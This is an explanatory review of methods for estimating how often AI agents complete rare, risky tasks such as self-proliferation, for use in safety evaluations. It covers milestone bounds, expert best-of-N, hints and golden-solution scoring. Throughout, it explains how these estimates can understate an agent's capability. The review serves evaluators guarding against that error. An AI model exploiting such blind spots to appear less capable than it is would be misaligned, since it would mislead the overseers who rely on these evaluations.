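In 2024, Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling to improve on milestones. It keeps counting runs that have missed a milestone. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs of the repair task, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a while. Five have repaired the program, with a total weight of 0.05, and 95 have not, with a total of 0.95. The evaluator copies these five until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.001, and keeps 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.019. All 100 continue, and the final estimate is the total weight of the runs that find the right figure. A run that does so without repairing the program adds 0.019 to the estimate, whereas the chained milestone estimate would have ignored it.

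Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs, so a poor grouping only makes it less precise. They tested the technique on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1 time in 80,000 from a given opening. When they grouped unfinished stories first by the model's internal states and later by a toxicity score, the best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about one and a half times the true probability.

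These studies all estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of text, not how often an agent completes a long task. To use weighted ensemble sampling on an agent, an evaluator would need a good measure of progress, which milestones could provide, and a way to copy the agent's whole environment mid-run. Copying is feasible for files and programs in a closed test environment, but much harder when the agent has created an account on a real website or emailed someone.

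## What a record with no successes can prove

If an agent fails every trial at one milestone, the chained milestone estimate is zero, but this does not show that the agent could never complete the task. The evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the solve rate, as with failed trials of the whole task. Failures at several milestones can support a much lower bound than whole-task failures can, because the agent has to pass every milestone and the small pass rates are multiplied together.

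A bound on the solve rate in one trial is not enough for a release decision, because users may run a released model thousands of times. If the solve rate is 1 in 2,700, the chance of at least one success in 2,700 independent trials is 63 percent. Users may also save the agent's partial work and continue from it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what evaluators can conclude from an all-failure record about a whole series of attempts, which depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

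### Counting the ways to finish

The model has k milestones that the agent must pass in order and a budget of B attempts. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so a four-milestone trial that ends at the first failure takes between one and four attempts. A rule determines how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, while under full retention the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and retries the current one. Checkpoints that save progress at some milestones fall in between.

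Suppose the agent in the repair task, which passes each of its two stages 1 time in 20, has ten attempts. Under full reset, it has to succeed twice in a row. The final success can fall on any attempt from the second to the tenth, which makes nine possible positions, and each has a chance of at most 1 in 400. The total risk is therefore at most 9 in 400, or 2.25 percent. The exact figure is 2.14 percent, because a winning pair can start only when the agent is at the beginning of the task, and sometimes it is already halfway through. In general, the bound is

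(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i.

Under full retention, the two successes no longer have to be consecutive. They can fall on any two of the ten attempts, which makes 45 possible pairs and a bound of 45 in 400, or 11.25 percent. The exact figure is 8.6 percent, because the possibilities overlap and the count adds them as if they did not. The general bound is

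C(B, k) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where C(B, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from B.

The gap between the two rules widens as the budget grows. As long as the risk is small, doubling a large budget roughly doubles the risk under full reset. Under full retention, the same doubling multiplies the risk by about 4 for a task with two milestones and by about 16 for a task with four.

Real tasks may resemble either extreme. An agent whose account is banned after each mistake has to start again, which is close to full reset. An agent implementing a research paper would probably keep its downloaded data and working code after a failure, which is closer to full retention.

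### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied the model to the DeepMind record for the paper-implementation task, in which two Gemini models each failed ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

If the four success rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance that all forty runs fail is (1 − p₁)¹⁰(1 − p₂)¹⁰(1 − p₃)¹⁰(1 − p₄)¹⁰. The method rules out every combination of rates for which this chance is below 2.5 percent. Among the remaining combinations, the product of the four rates is largest when they all equal a single rate p for which (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025. This makes p about 8.8 percent and the product about 1 in 16,600.

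Considering the milestones together gives a much tighter bound than considering each one separately. Ten failures at a single milestone show only that its success rate is below about 31 percent, and multiplying that bound across four milestones gives an upper bound of 1 in 110 for the whole task. But all four rates are very unlikely to be that high, because if they were, all forty attempts would fail only about 1 time in 2.6 million.

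Under full reset with four milestones, the risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. This formula slightly overstates the risk, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also used a computer-assisted proof. Their program divided the remaining combinations of rates into about 1.3 million small regions and calculated an upper limit on the risk in each, always rounding up. At 185 attempts, the limit was below 1 percent in every region. At 186, the risk with four equal rates exceeds 1 percent, so this method cannot cover more than 185 attempts.

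Under full retention, the same record covers only 10 attempts by exact calculation, or 9 by the counting formula. A single checkpoint can remove most of the protection that resets provide. If the agent keeps its progress after the second milestone but otherwise starts again, the number of possible positions is C(B − 2, 2), and the counting bound covers 20 attempts.

The table shows how the results change with the amount of evidence, at 97.5 percent confidence. The full-reset figures come from the formula, and the full-retention figures are exact.

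| Milestones | Failures at each | Permitted risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

A record of 20 failures per milestone covers about 14 times as many attempts as a record of 10 under full reset, but less than twice as many under full retention. To show that the chance of completing a four-milestone task in a long campaign of a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

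The six-milestone row is also a reason for caution. Adding two milestones, with ten failures at each, raises the full-reset figure more than a thousandfold. Almost all of this increase comes from assuming that the success rates multiply, so the largest budgets in the table depend most on that assumption.

### Credible and confidence bounds

The DeepMind team had already published a bound for this task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that it put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700. That figure was the upper end of a 97.5 percent credible interval, which means something different from a confidence bound.

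To calculate a credible bound, an evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the success rate before seeing any data. They then update the prior with the results and set the bound so that, given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 97.5 percent probability of being below it. The DeepMind team used a uniform prior for each milestone, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

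A confidence bound needs no prior, but it limits how often the procedure errs instead of assigning a probability to the success rate. Whatever the true rates are, an evaluator who follows the procedure will state a bound that is too low at most 2.5 percent of the time. The evaluator must fix the number of trials in advance and can make no claim under this procedure if any trial succeeds.

For the same forty failures, the confidence bound for one complete trial is the 1 in 16,600 calculated above, about six times lower than the credible bound. The gap is largely due to the uniform priors, which assume a high average success rate before any tests: one half at each milestone, or 1 in 16 for the whole task. With those priors, there is still about a 17 percent probability after forty failures that the true rate is above 1 in 16,600. This doesn't contradict the confidence bound, which doesn't measure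 the probability that this particular rate is low. An evaluator whose priors favoured low success rates would get a lower credible bound from the same data.

A campaign's chance of success grows with the number of trials, so neither single-trial figure is a limit for a whole campaign. If the true rate were 1 in 2,700, the chance of success would reach about 1 percent after 27 independent trials. At the confidence bound of 1 in 16,600, it would stay below 1 percent for 166 trials. Each of these is a complete trial, which starts from the beginning and ends at the first failure or at completion.

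### Prepared states and other routes

These bounds describe the agent in the model, and they carry over to real use only under several conditions. The model allows the agent to adapt, remember earlier attempts and get help from users. But it relies on a strict version of the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before.

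The assumption can fail when prepared states differ from the ones an agent reaches by itself. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, an earlier account of the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent, with 97.5 percent credibility, on the success rate for the task of modifying a small program twice. The second stage of that task started from poor solutions. In 100 full trials, the agent succeeded once by the planned route, which could be luck, since a rate of 0.3 percent would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time. But that rate would produce three or more correct final answers, as the agent did, less than half a percent of the time, so the bound was almost certainly too low for the chance of reaching the right answer.

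The model also requires that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. Not all of the DeepMind tasks meet this condition. In one, which involved building a software product, the agent was expected to sign up for an online service and then install the web framework Flask. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* points out that an agent could install Flask first. Unplanned routes are one reason milestone estimates tend to be too low, and an upper bound that omits these routes can also be too low. The article concludes that when critical decisions depend on success rates for realistic tasks, only end-to-end trials are reliable enough to estimate or bound those rates.

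Agents can also improve between attempts. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents up to six tries at computer tasks and compared plain retries with methods that let the agent learn from earlier failures. On small web-page tasks, an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 on its first try. It later solved 76 of these with plain retries and 118 with VEX², a memory method. Memory did not always help. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, another method, Reflexion, recovered 121 tasks, while plain retries recovered 129. But when memory does raise the chance of success, a fresh agent's first attempts no longer set an upper limit on the success rate of later ones.

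### A hidden cause shared by several attempts

A hidden cause shared by several attempts can make these bounds too low, just as the software package that determined the outcome of both stages of the repair task distorted the chained milestone estimate. In a two-milestone example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt fails in the rest. Tests in fresh environments give a success rate of r at each milestone, so under full retention the model's estimate of the chance of completing both in two attempts is r², but the true chance is r.

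A cause like this would remove nearly all the benefit of having four milestones in the record of forty failures. If every test started in a fresh environment, each would test the same hidden condition. Forty failures would then show only that the condition holds less than about 8.8 percent of the time, so the chance of completing the task in a single trial could be that high instead of 1 in 16,600.

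Engineers who test safety software have studied a similar problem. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derive bounds for systems with several software components without assuming that the components fail independently. Some of these systems fail only if every component fails, just as an agent completes a task only if it passes every milestone. For these systems, the bound is ln(1/α)/N, where α is 1 minus the confidence level and N is the total number of tests without a failure. With forty tests and 97.5 percent confidence, the bound is about 9.2 percent, no better than from forty tests of the whole system.

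So the milestone method's advantage in this case comes entirely from its assumption about dependence. An evaluator who accepts the assumption can show that the chance of success in one trial is below 1 percent with 12 failures, three at each of four milestones. Without the assumption, the evaluator needs about 370 failures, and running the whole task each time would be just as informative.

Nuclear safety tests show what it takes to meet such conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo describe how the protection system at the British power station Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that it would fail less than 1 time in 1,000. The relevant standard assumes more than 100 tests, independent of one another and drawn from the same distribution as real emergencies. The tests are plausibly independent because the system normally resets after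 each shutdown and its software always starts from the same state. An agent that continues from its own earlier work does not start from the same state each time.

The tests can also share a cause of failure, such as a faulty machine. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming the tests are independent. Its results concern software that passes every test, but the statistical problem is similar when every attempt fails.

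### Dividing trials among milestones

An evaluator with a fixed number of trials should usually divide them equally among the milestones, because extra trials at one milestone do not make up for weak evidence at the others. If the forty trials had been split 25, 5, 5 and 5 and all had failed, the confidence bound for one complete trial would be about 1 in 5,800, nearly three times as high as with ten at each.

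Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that under full retention, an equal split is best for any budget, apart from rounding. Under full reset, an equal split becomes best as the budget grows and the risk becomes very small. For smaller budgets, the best split can be slightly uneven. In one example with two milestones and three attempts, it gives the first milestone 48.65 percent of the trials.

Checkpoints can change which milestones are worth testing. Suppose an agent that fails at any of the first three milestones goes back to the start, but keeps its progress once it has passed the third. With enough attempts, an agent that reaches the fourth milestone will almost certainly pass it eventually, even if it rarely succeeds on a given attempt. Failures at the fourth milestone are then weak evidence about the risk of completing the whole task. For a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 and a budget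 of more than 285 attempts, the most efficient of the simple test plans in the paper leaves out this milestone. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) reaches a similar result for software, with an example in which the best plan gives no tests to one of five components.

Steps that always succeed need no trials either, but they can still affect the bound. If the agent must repeat a scripted setup step under full reset before each try at the first difficult milestone, a budget of 100 attempts allows at most 50 such tries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work through an example with six steps, three of which always succeed. For a permitted risk of 1 percent over 100 attempts, accounting for the repeated setup step reduces the number of failures needed from 78 to 63.

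## Expert best-of-N: measuring how much help an agent needs

An agent that fails every trial at a milestone may be one corrected command away from passing, or may have no idea how to begin. The upper bound on its solve rate is the same in both cases. Expert best-of-N is meant to distinguish them by having a person steer the agent through the milestone and measuring how much steering it needs.

### One guided step

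At each step, the software samples N possible actions from the agent (16 in the DeepMind study), removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability the model gives to the full text of each, highest first. The expert picks the first one they think will make progress. The software carries it out, adds the result to the agent's history and samples the next list. In the version that Højmark and colleagues tested, a run succeeds if the agent submits the correct final answer and fails if it submits a wrong one or runs out of messages.

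Choosing the action at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Learning that an event of probability p has happened conveys −log₂ p bits. Before the expert chooses, the method assigns position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Each probability equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so they add up to 1 over an infinite list and 16/17 over a list of 16. The remaining 1/17, about 6 percent, can represent the chance that the list contains nothing useful.

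The assumed probabilities fall as i rises, so choosing an action that is less likely under the model counts as more help. They also fall fairly slowly. If each position were half as likely as the one before, choosing position 16 would count as 16 bits of help, but under this prior it counts as about 8.

The evaluator adds up the bits over the whole run. A total of b bits converts to a probability of 2^(−b), which is the same as multiplying the assumed probabilities together. A guided run of the repair task might look like this:

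| Step | Position chosen | Bits | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the program | 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| Run it and read the error message | 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| Correct the faulty line | 3 | 3.6 | 1 in 12 |
| Calculate the figure from the output | 2 | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| Whole run | | 8.2 | 1 in 288 |

The result is near the true solve rate of 1 in 400, but only by luck. If the agent had the harmless habit of listing its files after every step, four more messages at position 1 would lower the estimate to 1 in 4,608.

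### The price of an easy step

Expert best-of-N counts one bit for an action even if the agent would take it every time, which amounts to giving that action a 50 percent chance. Eight such steps add up to eight bits, or an estimated success rate of 1 in 256 (0.4 percent). In one of the ten tasks in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the agent must submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on, for eight milestones. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved this task in 96 of 100 trials, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4 percent, which is what choosing the first action eight times would produce.

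Højmark and colleagues explain the error by treating a guided run as a form of importance sampling, in which the expert makes success more common. The right weight for an action is p/q, where p is the probability that the agent takes it unaided and q is the probability that it occurs in a guided run. If the expert chose among useful actions in proportion to how often the agent produces them, p/q would equal the share of the agent's actions that are useful. A step at which 95 percent of actions are useful should then have a weight of 0.95, but the method never gives a step more than 0.5.

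The error is largest on easy steps. If the list were endless and in random order, the average weight would be 0.50 for a step where every action is useful, 0.31 where half are and 0.083 where a tenth are. The formula is nearly right for the hard steps, which are the ones evaluators care about, and most of the error comes from the routine steps around them.

The method can also make an agent look better than it is, because the list is not in random order. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so short actions tend to rank above long ones. If 14 of the 16 samples are long, useless plans and the other two are short, correct commands, a correct command may come first. The step is then scored as one bit, or a 1 in 2 chance, although the agent takes a useful action only 1 time in 8. The estimate is usually too low, but it is not a reliable lower bound on the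 solve rate.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues ran the method on the same ten tasks they used for the chained milestone estimate. They did three guided runs per task and compared the average estimate with the share of 100 full trials that reached the right final answer. They left out guided runs that failed, because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. This choice can only raise the estimates, but they were still too low for all ten tasks.

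Expert best-of-N gave an average estimated solve rate of 3 percent, while the average measured rate was 58 percent. The estimates were off by factors ranging from about four to at least 500. The largest error was for a marathon pace calculation that the agent got right in a quarter of its trials, where the estimate rounds to 0.0 percent.

The estimates hardly put tasks in the right order, which would have made them useful even though they are all too low. Their rank correlation with the measured success rates is only about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method gave the doubling task half the estimated success rate of a task that required modifying a small program twice. The model actually solved the doubling task in 96 percent of trials and the program modification task in 3 percent.

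Three runs per task is a small sample, and the models are old. But counting at least one bit per message would distort the results with any sample or model, and it lowers the estimates more for newer agents because they work for longer. A run of 200 messages counts as at least 200 bits, which converts to a success probability of less than 1 in 10^60 even if the agent needed no help.

### Other ways to price the help

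Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can reliably convert bits into a solve rate. Suppose an easy task has a low bit count and a hard task has a high one. Adding a trivial step to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, raises its bit count by one and leaves its solve rate almost unchanged. After enough of these additions, the two tasks have the same bit count but very different solve rates, so no formula can give the right solve rate for both.

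They add that a different prior might ease the problem slightly without solving it. Scoring the first position as zero help would require giving it a prior probability of 1, which would leave nothing for the other positions. Any fixed set of scores that allows for help at all must therefore count some help even for an easy step. The argument does not rule out scores that depend on how likely the model was to take the action anyway.

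*Priced Guidance* (2026) uses prices of this kind to study whether language models can come up with future research ideas. The model questions a guide that knows the target idea, and an answer to which the model had given probability p counts as −log₂ p bits. If the model instead drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, with no guide, it would get the same sequence with probability exactly 2^(−b), where b is the total number of bits. An answer that the model was 99 percent sure of counts as about 0.01 bits, so it would have a 92 percent chance of getting eight such answers without the guide. Counting each answer as a full bit would put that chance at 1 in 256. The chance of reaching the target may be higher than 2^(−b), because other sequences might also lead to it.

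The probability of an agent's action is harder to measure because the agent can word the same command in many ways, each with a tiny probability. In an earlier account of their experiments, Højmark and his co-authors proposed the Expert Completion Ratio, which counts useful actions instead. At each step, the software samples ten actions and keeps duplicates. The expert counts how many would make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. The useful share estimates the success rate at that step, and the evaluator combines these rates as in a chained milestone estimate, treating every message as a milestone. When all ten actions are useful, a weak prior keeps the step's estimate at 99.8 percent instead of 100. Eight such steps give 98.4 percent, the figure the team recorded for the doubling task.

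| Task | Measured solve rate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa (deduce who gave no gift) | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence (three linked scripts) | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
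| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales (analyse a spreadsheet) | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Doubling | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Average | 58.2% | 3.0% | 40.5% |

The Expert Completion Ratio ranks the tasks in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, but it is too low for eight of the ten tasks, and far too low for the freon task. If anything, the comparison was biased against the ratio, because the team counted its unfinished runs as zero but left unfinished expert best-of-N runs out of the average.

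The new method makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that an action that makes no progress always leads to failure. Suppose that at each of five steps, an agent mistypes a file name a third of the time, sees the error message and corrects itself. Multiplying the shares of useful actions gives a 13 percent chance of success, although the agent nearly always recovers. Such recoveries are common. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Even in successful runs, they labelled 4 to 14 percent of the steps as incorrect or harmful, depending on the benchmark that supplied the tasks.

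The other assumption is that the agent is equally likely to succeed after any useful action. If the agent can finish from only half of its repairs, as in an earlier example, an expert who always continues from the best repair would double both the measured success rate for the second stage and the estimate for the whole task. The two assumptions cause errors in opposite directions, but the errors do not necessarily cancel out.

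Expert best-of-N can also miss useful actions that are rare. If only 1 action in 20 is useful, a sample of ten contains no useful action 60 percent of the time, and the run ends there. The team expected its method to be better calibrated than expert best-of-N for rare successes but had not yet tested this on many difficult tasks. The team left the Expert Completion Ratio out of the later paper, which recommends techniques from rare-event sampling instead.

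### What guided runs are good for

Expert best-of-N fails as a way to estimate solve rates, but it is more useful for finding out what an agent can do with a little help. Højmark and colleagues consider it more versatile than the milestone method because it also works on tasks that cannot be divided into a fixed sequence of steps. They also say it uncovers rarer behaviour.

Suppose a task has six steps, and at each of them 1 action in 10 is useful. On its own, an agent would complete the task about once in a million trials. With 16 samples per step, at least one is useful 81 percent of the time, so about 29 percent of guided runs would have a useful action available at every step. An expert who can recognise the useful actions would therefore need three or four runs, on average, to see the agent complete the task. Every action in such a run comes from the agent, so the evaluator learns that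 the agent can produce each one in that situation. This matters if the concern is misuse by a skilled person, who could guide the agent in the same way.

The list of chosen positions also shows where the agent needed help. In the example above, the agent was weakest at correcting the faulty line, which can't be seen from the total of 8.2 bits. If evaluators publish the position at every step, readers can skip the steps that added only one bit and look at the few that added more.

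Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) uses the total to compare three models on ten self-proliferation tasks. None of the models completed any of the tasks end to end.

| Model | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order. When models attempt the same tasks, routine steps add a similar number of bits to each model's total, so the differences between models are more informative than the totals. The totals are meaningless as probabilities, since 11,046 bits would be less than 1 in 10^3,000.

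Choosing from lists also seems unlikely to produce such totals. With 16 samples, a step adds at most 8.1 bits, so reaching 11,046 bits would take at least 1,366 guided steps. The totals may include milestones that the evaluators had to score using the probability of a golden solution instead, which can add far more bits.

### How far experts agree

The score depends on who the expert is. If one expert accepts the first action on the list and another accepts only the fourth, the assumed probability for that step is 1 in 2 with the first expert and 1 in 20 with the second. Three such disagreements in the same direction change the final estimate by a factor of 1,000. An expert may also reject a valid action because it follows a route they had not considered, which makes the agent seem to need more help than it does.

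The best evidence on this kind of judgement comes from AgentProcessBench. Two experts independently labelled each step in its 1,000 runs and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement on single steps, but if disagreements were independent, the two experts would agree on every step of a 20-step run only about 10 percent of the time.

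Those experts also had an easier job than an expert who guides an agent. They could see the whole run, including what happened after each step, whereas a guide has to judge an action before the agent carries it out. Fan and colleagues also gave them official solutions and labels from three language models for reference, because pilot studies had found the labels less consistent on complex tasks. The experts could also call a step neutral, for instance when the agent opened a valid web page and got an error. A guide doesn't have that option and must decide whether sensible exploration counts as progress.

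Agreement also falls as the distinctions become finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people labelled 90 passages from agent runs by kind of action, with a kappa of 0.81 for broad categories and 0.44 for subcategories. Deciding which of 16 similar actions is the first useful one is probably closer to labelling subcategories. However, a disagreement between neighbouring positions matters less than one between the top and the middle of the list.

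Replacing the expert with a language model would make the method cheaper and more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In AgentProcessBench, labels from three reference models, all from late 2025, matched the final human labels only 67 to 72 percent of the time. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and found that the models were biased towards labelling steps as correct and had difficulty telling neutral steps from errors. A judge with this bias would accept actions too high on the list and make agents look more capable than they are.

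Published uses of the method have not measured this source of error. The method gives a single number without a confidence interval. To estimate one, an evaluator would need several experts to guide the agent through the same task, each reading up to 16 actions at every step.

### Interventions

Several newer evaluations count help in simpler units than bits. *CowPilot* (2025), a system in which a person and an agent share control of a web browser, records how many steps each takes, how often the person intervenes, and whether the agent can finish the task alone afterwards. These figures are easy to collect and understand, but one intervention can range from a single click to most of the task.

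A person who takes over can also do things the agent never would have. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a person could step in when agents working in professional software went wrong. On one group of code editor tasks, this raised the success rate of the model Qwen2.5-VL from 6.7 to 66.7 percent and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. The higher rate measures the person and the agent together, so it is little evidence of how close the agent was to succeeding alone. For this reason, expert best-of-N restricts the expert to choosing among the agent's own actions.

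ProSoftArena also tested a version in which the agent got help only if it asked. The gains were limited because the agents seldom asked. A measure based on requests for help would therefore have made them look more independent than they were.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen pass rate. The agent first works alone. If it falls short, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, then give advice and preferences, and so on through five levels of involvement. The result is a level rather than a number of bits, and finding it can take five runs of the full test. The paper makes a good case for measuring help. An agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so once a user clicks to approve pose similar risks, but a test that counts only unaided successes puts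 them in different risk categories.

### Hints and partial solutions

Evaluators can also give help before the agent starts, as hints. Every agent then receives the same help, and no expert has to watch the run. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 successive improvements that volunteers had made to a small language model's training speed. The agents received the code from before each improvement and, in some runs, one or more hints: pseudocode, a plain-language description, or a short paper. Without hints, no agent achieved more than 20 percent of the human speed-up on average. Agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini achieved about 40 percent with pseudocode and up to 46 percent with all three hints.

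More help did not always improve results. The longer descriptions helped o3-mini much less than the pseudocode did. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, apparently because they attempted complex changes and introduced bugs, but they did much better with all three hints. The value of a hint thus depends on the model, so an evaluator cannot treat each hint as a fixed amount of help.

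Those models are old, but hints still help much stronger ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains puzzles from an online community, and the original posters included hints with some of them. On 40 such puzzles, removing the hints lowered the score of GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 points and that of Claude Opus 5.5 by 15. Nearly all the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. On puzzles that never had hints, repeating the test changed the scores by at most 1.4 points.

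Hints are especially useful for comparing models that fail almost everything. *Graders should cheat* (2025) divided the reference solutions to hard mathematics and science problems into three hints and revealed them one at a time. One or two hints revealed clear differences between models that were indistinguishable without help. With all three, the gap nearly closed again because the problems had become too easy.

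The most ambitious use of hints is to forecast when models will succeed without them. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and varied the share revealed from nothing to everything. They removed the final answers from the solutions so that models could not copy them. Accuracy rose smoothly with the share revealed, even for models that scored almost zero on their own. It rose in a similar way with the size of the model, so that one S-shaped curve roughly described both effects. In its simplest form, the curve is

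accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the share of the solution revealed, and the three β values are constants that the evaluator fits to the data. The ratio β₂/β₁ is an exchange rate between help and size. Expert best-of-N sets the price of help in advance with a formula, whereas this method measures it.

To make a forecast, the evaluator fits the curve to small models' scores at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the size of a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to forecast how the 32-billion-parameter version would score on a mathematics competition. A curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores predicted almost 100 percent, but the true accuracy was 12 percent. The forecast based on hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families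 and benchmarks they tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This method comes close to the continuous measure that the DeepMind team had wanted.

So far, the evidence covers questions a model answers in one turn, not tasks an agent carries out over many steps. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish the task from there. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) does something similar with coding tasks to predict how well a model will perform after further training. Before that training, models typically solve none of the tasks, however many attempts they get. The evaluators therefore start the model just before the decisive step of a stronger agent's successful run and check whether any of K attempts solves the task. Like the later stages of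 a chained milestone estimate, this tests whether a model can finish from a good position, but not whether it could reach that position itself.

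## Scoring against a golden solution

Expert best-of-N doesn't work if the agent never proposes a useful action, because the expert then has no good option to choose. For such cases, the DeepMind team took a golden solution and calculated how likely the model was to write it. This method gives a score even for an agent that has never made any progress.

More often, evaluators who have a known good solution compare the agent's finished work with it. They may check whether the two match, or measure how close the agent came to a human's result.

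### The probability of one exact text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. To score a golden solution, the evaluator feeds it through the model and records the probability of each token the human wrote, given everything before it. The score is the product of the probabilities for the tokens the agent would have to write, which are its commands and any written reasoning. The instructions and tool outputs just provide context.

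Suppose the golden solution to the repair task has 500 such tokens, and the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.9. The product is 0.9^500, or about 1 in 10^23, which is 76 bits in the units of expert best-of-N. If 0.9 is instead the ordinary average, the product can be far smaller, because a single token with a probability of one in a million, such as an odd variable name, makes the product a million times smaller.

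The score depends heavily on the solution's length. With the same average per token, a 50-token solution would score about 1 in 200 and a 5,000-token solution about 1 in 10^229.

The probability of the golden solution is a lower bound on the solve rate. The solve rate is the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that end in success, and the golden solution is one of them.

The bound holds only if the evaluator scores the same agent that would run in a trial, with the same settings. With randomness set to zero, for example, the software always takes the most probable token, so a solution that contains any other token cannot appear, however large the product is. The solution must also pass the grader and fit within the agent's budget. The product treats the tool outputs as certain, so if a website used in the solution loads only half the time, the evaluator has to halve the bound.

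Agents that reason before they act are a further problem, because they will almost never produce a human solution that contains only commands. If an evaluator makes the model skip its reasoning, the score describes a different agent. Writing the reasoning by hand avoids this, but may add thousands of tokens to the product of token probabilities.

Even a valid lower bound may be too low to be useful. An agent that never fails could also score 1 in 10^23 if its solution had 76 places where it picked at random between two equally good wordings, because 2^76 is about 10^23. An agent that succeeds 1 time in 400 would get about the same score with 67 such places, so the score doesn't distinguish a perfect agent from a poor one. Adding up the probabilities of a thousand different golden solutions, if they were all about equally likely, would raise the bound only to 1 in 10^20. Safety evaluators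 usually need an upper bound, and mistaking this lower bound for an estimate could lead them to dismiss a capable agent as harmless.

### Change across models

The score is more useful for comparing models on the same solution. If the average probability rises from 0.90 to 0.92 between one model and the next, the product grows by a factor of about 60,000, even though both models may still fail every trial. The DeepMind team wanted to plot this kind of gradual change over time. However, the score can also rise because the newer model saw the solution in training. The lower bound still holds, since the agent could reproduce the text, but the score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on similar tasks without a published solution.

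*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested whether such scores track success. For each model, it averaged the probabilities of a benchmark's reference solutions and related the average to pass@k with the curve

−log(pass@k) = a + b × (−log G)^c,

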